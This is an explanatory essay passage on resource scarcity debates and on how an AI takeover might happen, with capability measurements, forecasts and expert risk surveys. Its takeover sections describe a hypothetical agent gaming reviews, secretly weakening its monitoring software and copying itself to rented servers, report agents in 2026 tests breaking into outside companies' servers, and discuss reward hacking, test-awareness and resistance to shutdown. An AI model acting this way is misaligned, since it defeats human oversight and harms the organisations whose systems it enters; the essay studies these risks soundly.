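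These results are weaker evidence of scarcity than they seem. The 99 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and six wins out of ten could easily be chance. The bet also favoured Ehrlich, because a price can more than double but can't fall by more than 100%. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, he gains $200 on the first and loses only $100 on the second. He can therefore win most of the bets in a century when prices go up and down and end where they started. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately by decade, each man won about half the time.

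The result also depends on how prices are measured. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* measures them by the hours a manual worker must work to pay them, and Simon then wins 54.2% of the time. Metals look more abundant by this measure than by inflation-adjusted prices because wages have grown faster than consumer prices. It is a good measure of what workers can afford, but a weaker measure of how hard metals are to mine.

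### Whether metals are running out

Prices over a century are better evidence about scarcity than the result of any ten-year bet. After inflation, the five metals cost about as much as they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If the world were running out of these metals, their prices should have risen as output grew.

Mining has still become harder. In Chile, the largest copper producer, the average ore grade fell by about 30% in the fifteen years to 2021, to 0.7%. At that grade, a tonne of copper takes at least 143 tonnes of ore, compared with 100 tonnes at a grade of 1%. Bigger machines and better chemistry have so far made up for the extra rock, but processing it uses more energy and water, and many Chilean mines are in a desert. Unlike oil, though, copper can be reused, and scrap provides about a third of the supply.

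Sudden shortages of metals are more likely than depletion. China dominates the supply of tungsten, which is used in drills and armour-piercing weapons, and in February 2025 it restricted exports of some tungsten products. By March 2026 the European price had risen by 557%, according to *Munitions metal tungsten outshines gold, copper in 557% rally*, even though the ore had not run out. As with the Strait of Hormuz, buyers had come to depend on a supply that one government could restrict. New mines and recycling can reduce that dependence, but a mine often takes more than ten years to open.

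### The Limits to Growth model

Simon treats each resource separately, and a shortage of one metal does leave time to find another. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) argued that solving one shortage can create the next problem. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. The team built a computer model, World3, that links population, industry, food, services, pollution and non-renewable resources for the world as a whole.

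In the model, collapse can begin long before any resource runs out. As miners exhaust the best deposits, extraction uses more of the world's machinery. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, five of which wear out each year, and each machine outside mining produces enough to build 0.06 new ones a year. If mining uses five machines, the other 95 produce 5.7 new ones a year and the stock grows. If mining uses 20, the other 80 produce only 4.8 and the stock shrinks. With fewer machines, the economy can spend less on fertiliser, irrigation and health care, so food and services decline. Population keeps growing for a while, because the parents of the next generation are already alive, then falls as death rates rise.

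Extra resources only postpone the decline. When *The Limits to Growth* doubled the resources in its model, industry grew for longer and released more pollution, which harmed crops and health after a delay. Extra oil likewise only delays the peak on Hubbert's curve. The original book had twelve scenarios, and the only one without a decline combined better technology with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output.

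#### Comparisons with data

The physicist Graham Turner compared the model with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time the original "business as usual" scenario fitted best. Herrington repeated the comparison in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), using a newer version of the model, ten variables and a fourth scenario, which assumes doubled resources.

| Scenario | Outcome in the model | Variables it fitted best |
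|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual, double the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very fast technical progress | Moderate decline as technology gets expensive | 7 |
| Fast technical progress and limits on growth | Stable population, high welfare | 3 |

Ties count for each scenario involved, so the numbers add up to more than ten. In the two best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within about a decade of 2020, but only one ends in collapse. Newspapers that reported that the prediction of collapse had been confirmed left this out.

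The fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the scenarios barely differ before 2020 and nearly any of them would match the past about equally well. All four also underestimated food per person, which matters most for survival. They put it 10–15% below the real level and falling, when it was still rising. The gap in level is within Herrington's 20% margin, and the trend figures are sensitive to small changes, but a model that predicts hunger should be more accurate about food.

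*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted the model's settings to match the data more closely. The model still collapsed, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. A 2015 recalibration by Roberto Pasqualino and colleagues found that people had invested more in food production, services and pollution control than the doubled-resources scenario assumed. They didn't run their version into the future, so it can't show whether that extra investment would prevent a collapse. Neither study tests the model's basic design, because both adjusted the settings but kept the same feedbacks.

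#### Objections to using it as a forecast

In all the book's graphs, the declines start after 2000. The best-known objection to the book, that it predicted resources would run out by 1990, is therefore mistaken.

Economists had a better objection, that World3, like Hubbert's curve, leaves out prices and the substitutes they encourage. Robert Solow made this point in 1973, and the history of metals since then largely supports him. The objection is much less convincing for pollution and groundwater, where those who do the damage often pay nothing. The modellers replied that their fast-technology scenario already assumes more innovation than markets had delivered. In the 2004 version, pollution per unit of output falls by 4% a year, and industry still declines.

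Small changes to the settings can also move the model's turning points a long way. Turner repeated some of the critics' tests and found that the pattern of overshoot and collapse remained but the dates and heights changed, which is a good reason to distrust any date taken from the model. World3 also treats humanity as a single population with one average income, so it can't show a famine in one country while another has a surplus, which is how shortages of food and water have usually happened.

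*The Limits to Growth* was meant to show how delays can carry growth past a limit before anyone reacts, not to give exact dates. Overpumped aquifers are an example on a smaller scale. The IMF forecasts 3.4% world growth in 2027, which gives no sign of the halt that the best-fitting scenarios show around 2030. Those scenarios diverge much more clearly after 2020, so data from the next few years will be a far better test than any comparison so far.

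## How an AI takeover would happen and how soon

No AI takeover has happened before, so researchers have to reason about the danger step by step. For a takeover to happen, AI systems would have to become capable enough to win control, pursue aims their makers did not intend, and be able to act on those aims, and people would have to fail to stop them. Evidence about AI systems' abilities and unintended aims has grown a great deal in 2026, but people have so far stopped the systems known to have gone beyond their limits.

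### The argument step by step

Suppose a shipping company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, the job of raising profits. More money, more computing power and access to other companies' systems would all help, and the agent can't raise profits once someone has switched it off. The same is true of almost any other goal. An agent that plans far enough ahead may therefore gather resources and resist a shutdown, even though nobody asked it to and it doesn't hate people.

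*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* explains why people might build such agents anyway. Companies have strong incentives to build capable agents, and one that only looks safe may be much easier to make than one that is safe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that a system with "situational awareness" can tell whether it is in training or in use, so it could behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

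In one possible scenario, an AI company uses thousands of copies of one agent to write its code and run its experiments. Training has taught the agent to get high scores, including by tricks that its reviewers miss. Stricter reviews lower its scores, so it secretly weakens the monitoring software it maintains. It then copies itself to rented servers and pays for them with stolen money. When the engineers notice, they need the same agent's help to investigate.

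Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 6%; at 80% each, it is about 41%. (Carlsmith's total for his six premises was about 5% by 2070.) Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the total, which is a good reason to look at the evidence for each step separately.

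### What AI systems can do

The most quoted measure of AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs and H is the horizon, the chance of success is roughly

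P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half. If b is 1, the system reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as H.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper estimated a doubling time of seven months, but more recent estimates are about four months.

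An agent with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. The human testers also start without knowing the project, so someone already working on it would often be faster.

The longest horizons are very uncertain too. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could test its limits. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes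 to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the idea of a steady trend, but it makes the recent gains look more impressive, since they came in the harder range.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models' abilities on tasks that a computer can check are still growing exponentially, while their judgement lags. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newest models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", while designs from models a year ago were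 clearly below it.

The gap is wider in real jobs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from two AI companies to estimate the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter raised to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam's adjustments are debatable, and the data series is short. But the tasks come from the companies' own research, and such tasks matter more for a takeover than tidy test problems do.

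The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that AI systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control. At the time, the leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. To cause a loss of control, a system would also have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The February assessment used evidence from before December 2025, which is old for this field. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low.

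### AI that speeds up AI research

Judgements about what AI can do could go out of date much faster if AI speeds up its own development. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in its full form AI systems design their successors without human help.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to see how much AI was speeding up the company's own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

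Both figures depend a lot on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it counted all developers' models. Part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

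Outsiders can't settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

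Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This can be true even if research goes only twice as fast, because AI may not speed up every part of a project. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, which is a speed-up of 1.85. Staff may also overestimate their gains. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

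Humans still direct the research, and AI agents have been much less useful without them. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. Four models made no meaningful progress, and the other two sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR roughly estimates that human contestants spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 would have bought about 4%. Newer models may do better.

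Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how fast it gets harder and how much each advance speeds it up. Suppose each advance takes 50% more work than the last because the easy ideas are gone. If each advance also makes research twice as fast, the time between advances shrinks from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7. If each makes research only 25% faster, that time grows from 12 months to more than 14 and then to 17. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck big enough to stop further progress, but its detailed analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

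### Aims that nobody intended

Companies train AI systems by rewarding results that score well, because they can't simply write aims into them. The systems learn whatever raises the score. If a programming test checks only the final answer, a system may learn to look for the stored answer instead of writing the program. METR finds enough cheating of this kind that its reviewers check suspicious runs by hand before it publishes a time horizon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become better at finding loopholes in tests and at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

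The most serious cases became public in the summer of 2026. During a security test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into another company's servers without permission. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. METR investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

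These incidents show that capable agents can pursue aims nobody gave them and break into real systems to do so, but they are weaker evidence that an agent would seek control over people. Wanting a higher score on one test is a narrow aim that ends with the test, whereas a takeover would require an aim that lasts for months or years and carries over from one task to another. The testers had also asked the agents to practise hacking, which makes the break-ins less surprising than if the agents had been booking flights. Still, an agent with a narrow aim could become dangerous, because it may start gathering power if controlling more computers raises its score.

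### Whether people could stop it

An AI system that escaped would still depend on people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, so a system that wrecked the economy would soon lose its own power supply. To keep running, it would have to get people to operate the machines through payment, deception or threats, or wait until robots could replace them. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that software could take over suddenly and stay in control, but a weaker reason to rule out great harm, because a system could attack a power grid even if the attack also shut it down.

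People stopped the agents in 2026, and OpenAI suspended some of its training. Future attempts could be harder to catch and far more numerous. If monitoring stops 99% of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An AI that escaped would still be far from taking over, but copies of it on servers in several countries would be hard to delete.

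Companies also have commercial reasons to keep going. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Anthropic has promised to make its models harder to steal and its monitoring more thorough by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point. METR thinks the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which gives little warning if people can identify it only months later.

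### Losing influence slowly

People might also lose control without any AI system escaping. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage even where they can't vote. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose this leverage.

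An AI takeover could happen without anyone intending it. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose business to a competitor that lets AI decide in seconds. Parents may see little point in paying for years of training for a job that AI will soon do. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, while those companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against any limits. Because the parts of society affect one another in these ways, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could protect one while losing the others.

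People might get richer at first. Labour has received about 60% of American output for more than a century. If output grew by 10% a year for twenty years while labour's share fell to 10%, output would end up 6.7 times as large and total wages would be about 12% higher. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are richer but receive a much smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

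Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their rulers can pay for the state without taxing citizens much, and many have been slow to share power, although political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. These governments still need people to run the oil industry and serve in the police, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that could function without such workers.

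Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, strike and change governments when a technology threatens them, and countries adopt it at different speeds. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. His objection is a good argument against any claim that humans will inevitably lose their influence. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early on, when the loss of influence is still small and easy to ignore.

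The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had not affected overall employment, though demand for young workers had weakened in some exposed occupations, such as writing. These figures gave little sign that people were gradually ceding control to AI, but people who hand over decisions willingly may not find out for years that they can't take them back.

### Forecasts of timing

Most forecasts about AI estimate when it will gain a particular ability. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", a system that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has questions about two levels of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and a group of superforecasters in April and May 2026, using a very demanding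 definition.

| Forecast | What would have to exist | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that does all of an AI company's coding | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Metaculus, easier question | One system that passes several language tests and plays a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system that also passes a long test of conversation and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
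| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions, so even the dates for "general AI" refer to different things. A system could write all of a company's code years before it outperformed most lawyers, doctors and managers. Another could pass every written test and still be unable to build the model car.

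The Institute's dates assume that such AI will exist before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so their answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and such AI becomes more likely than not only after that date. This estimate is approximate, because medians from separate questions aren't always consistent with each other.

Forecasters also disagree about which trend to extend. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI. At 80% success, that horizon was about 4 hours in early 2026. It would have to double nine times to reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That would happen in early 2029 if it doubled every four months, and in mid-2031 if it doubled every seven. Starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI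 in October 2026, it would take nearly thirteen doublings, which moves the dates to early 2031 and spring 2034. Naam thinks even these growth rates are too high for real work, because the OpenAI figure rose much more slowly between June and October.

All the forecasts in the table came out before METR's report on Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi considers progress several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario and thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Naam finds that the same scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Both can be partly right, because Zvi is looking at the pace of research and Naam at what agents can finish without help.

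None of these dates is a forecast of a takeover. An automated coder in 2029 would have some of the abilities a takeover requires, but it might have no harmful aims, or people might keep it under control. The slow version of a takeover could take decades more. But a takeover doesn't require AI that beats professionals in every office job, since a system that was very good at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous sooner. The forecasts are most useful for judging how long people have to prepare.

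### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly by predicting text and so lack the understanding of the physical world that a child gets from living in it. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, it gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

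The growth in time horizons counts against the argument about errors. Agents now finish tasks with hundreds of steps, which requires them to make fewer mistakes or to notice and correct them. LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger, since there is far less evidence of progress in robotics than in software. But a takeover by software would require skill with computers and people before it required physical skill.

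In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, praised the care METR had taken with its tasks in 2025. He thought the premise was flawed, however, because the time a person needs is an odd measure of how hard a task is for a machine. He also rejected claims that within a year AI would handle most messy tasks that take more than an hour. The results from OpenAI and Google give that doubt some support. Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people and that, unlike real work, its tasks seldom carry penalties for mistakes or involve other agents.

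These objections are better reasons to doubt a precise date than to dismiss the danger. If benchmarks overstate AI's ability by a factor of 30, AI would reach a given level about five doublings later, or 20 months to three years at the rates METR has measured. The delay would be much longer if AI is improving more slowly at messy work, as Naam suspects. LeCun may be right that language models are a dead end, but he is trying to build human-level AI another way, and similar questions about its aims and control would arise if he succeeded.

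### Whether power or chips would run out first

The world as a whole can supply the electricity that data centres are expected to need by 2030, although some people think that shortages will stop AI before it becomes dangerous. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the world total, and only part of that went to AI. The IEA expects their use to double by 2030, which would bring their share to about 3%.

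Local limits are more serious. Data centres cluster in a few places, where a new connection to the grid can take years, and makers of gas turbines have long waiting lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names energy and data as bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. A shortage could delay new data centres, but the existing ones would keep running. Each generation of chips also does more computation with the same electricity, and better methods reduce the computation needed.

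The 2026 oil shock severely tested the idea that an energy shortage would protect people from AI, because AI investment kept growing through it. In the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. Oil generates less than 3% of the world's electricity, so even a severe oil shortage hardly affects data centres directly. American data centres also run largely on domestic gas.

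Chips are the weaker point. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. It generates nearly half of its electricity from gas, and before the war about 30% of that gas came from Qatar. Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. A longer closure of the Strait of Hormuz could therefore do more damage by disrupting Taiwan's chip production than by raising the price of oil, and a war over Taiwan could stop most production of new AI chips for years. That would probably delay an AI takeover, but it would also be an economic disaster.

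If investors lost confidence in AI, as in the IMF's scenario of an AI slump, companies would train fewer large models, which might slow AI sooner than a lack of electricity would. But existing chips would get cheaper to rent, and researchers could keep improving the software that runs on them.

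## What experts and forecasters estimate

Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover rest on judgement, but some surveys ask the same people about several dangers, so their answers can at least be compared.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The most careful attempt at an estimate is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

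*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups so that the two sides had to argue with each other. Everyone then forecast again. Accurate forecasts could win cash prizes. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so on distant questions participants could also earn money by predicting what the others would say.

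The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) lists the median forecasts for human extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups rank AI first among the extinction risks. The specialists' estimate for AI is eight times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups think AI is a little over five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity. They differ more on pathogens, where the specialists' estimate is a hundred times as high as the superforecasters'.

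The superforecasters' order changes for a global catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity. They gave nuclear war 4% and AI 2.13%, according to Hadshar. This makes sense if a nuclear war would kill a huge number of people but leave survivors far from the targets, while a hostile AI might search for them. The specialists still put AI first, at 12% compared with 8% for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 9% among superforecasters and 20% among specialists for a catastrophe from any cause.

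The superforecasters' figures are better for comparing dangers, because the same people answered every question. The specialists' figures for AI and nuclear war come from separate groups, each made up of specialists in that danger. If people who study a danger for a living tend to fear it more, the AI specialists may be more worried than the nuclear specialists. We can't use the tournament's results to rank AI against economic collapse or depletion, because its list of risks includes neither.

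### Why debate did not close the gap

The organisers hoped the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into a shared estimate, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, but months of argument didn't produce one.

Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

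If sceptics and worriers expected much the same from AI in the short run, short-run events won't settle much of their disagreement. Karger's follow-up project with 22 participants tested this by searching for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. The median pair was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Participants estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would change their views enough to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. The dispute will therefore probably continue past 2030, whatever AI systems do before then.

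### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The percentages here are the probabilities the groups gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
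|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on all 38 questions and their views on long-range risks, so the results don't show that the superforecasters are too relaxed about AI's dangers as well. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, because both also made mistakes in other fields. For example, both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the specialists were further off. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

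The four AI results also count less against the forecasters than they seem to, since all four reflect the same jump in what language models could do and are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. That error still matters here, because part of the superforecasters' calm in 2022 probably came from thinking that powerful AI was a long way off. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the specialists gave 9%.

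### The 2026 panel

The Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked them about an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians, which can be compared with those from 2022.

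| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates for 2100 has shrunk from a factor of nearly six to about two. The expert panel of 2026 consists largely of different people from the specialists of 2022, so the narrower gap isn't evidence that either group persuaded the other. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 barely moved, even though AI had progressed much faster than they expected. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though only a little over half of the time to that date remained. Both groups answered before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July, so their estimates might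 be higher now.

The experts' answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimate is 10%, and the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause is 15%. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is fast and about 30% if it is slow. By a rough calculation, other causes add about five percentage points in either case. So experts who put AI first mostly do so because they expect fast progress, or can imagine it. Someone who expects slow progress could accept all their reasoning and still rank other dangers above AI.

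The superforecasters gave lower odds than the experts for larger disasters but higher odds for smaller ones. The Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave this a 70% chance by 2050 and the experts 62%. Both groups expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the most common causes. The superforecasters therefore think AI will probably cause a disaster of this size, but doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions of people.

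The choice of threshold also explains a much more alarming headline from June 2026. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds in late 2025 in which the experts saw one another's reasoning. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The resulting paper, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Droughts cost about $300 billion a year, so they would meet this definition every year. The MIT figure is compatible with the panel's 0.3% by 2030 because the two refer to events of very different size.

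### What AI researchers answer

Other surveys ask people who build or study AI, whether or not they have thought much about catastrophes. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four of them. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest, which researchers answered in December 2024.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
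|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). This is closer to an AI takeover than anything in the tournament, because it includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control. But the question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects the disaster in 2035 and one who expects it in 2400 can both answer 10%. Nobody can therefore convert the result into an annual probability.

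The median doubled between the last two surveys, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if many choose either 5% or 10%, a few switching from one to the other can double the median. The spread of answers is more informative. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, reports that in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

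Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of the researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general. These figures are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster. Different people answered each version, which could explain the gap, but a likelier explanation is that a named cause is easier to imagine. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive shift even more with the wording, by 56 years in the latest survey.

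The low response rate is also a problem. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and got 2,052 replies, some of which it removed because it had invited those people by mistake. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the result is too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the doomers' perspective. But the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably reaches too few of their staff, some of whom are among the most worried people in the field. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

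A researcher can see a 10% chance of losing everything to AI and still worry more about other risks. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said AI spreading false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer.

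### Personal estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the few people to have estimated the risk from nearly every danger. His 2020 book *The Precipice* gives the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He estimated the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6.

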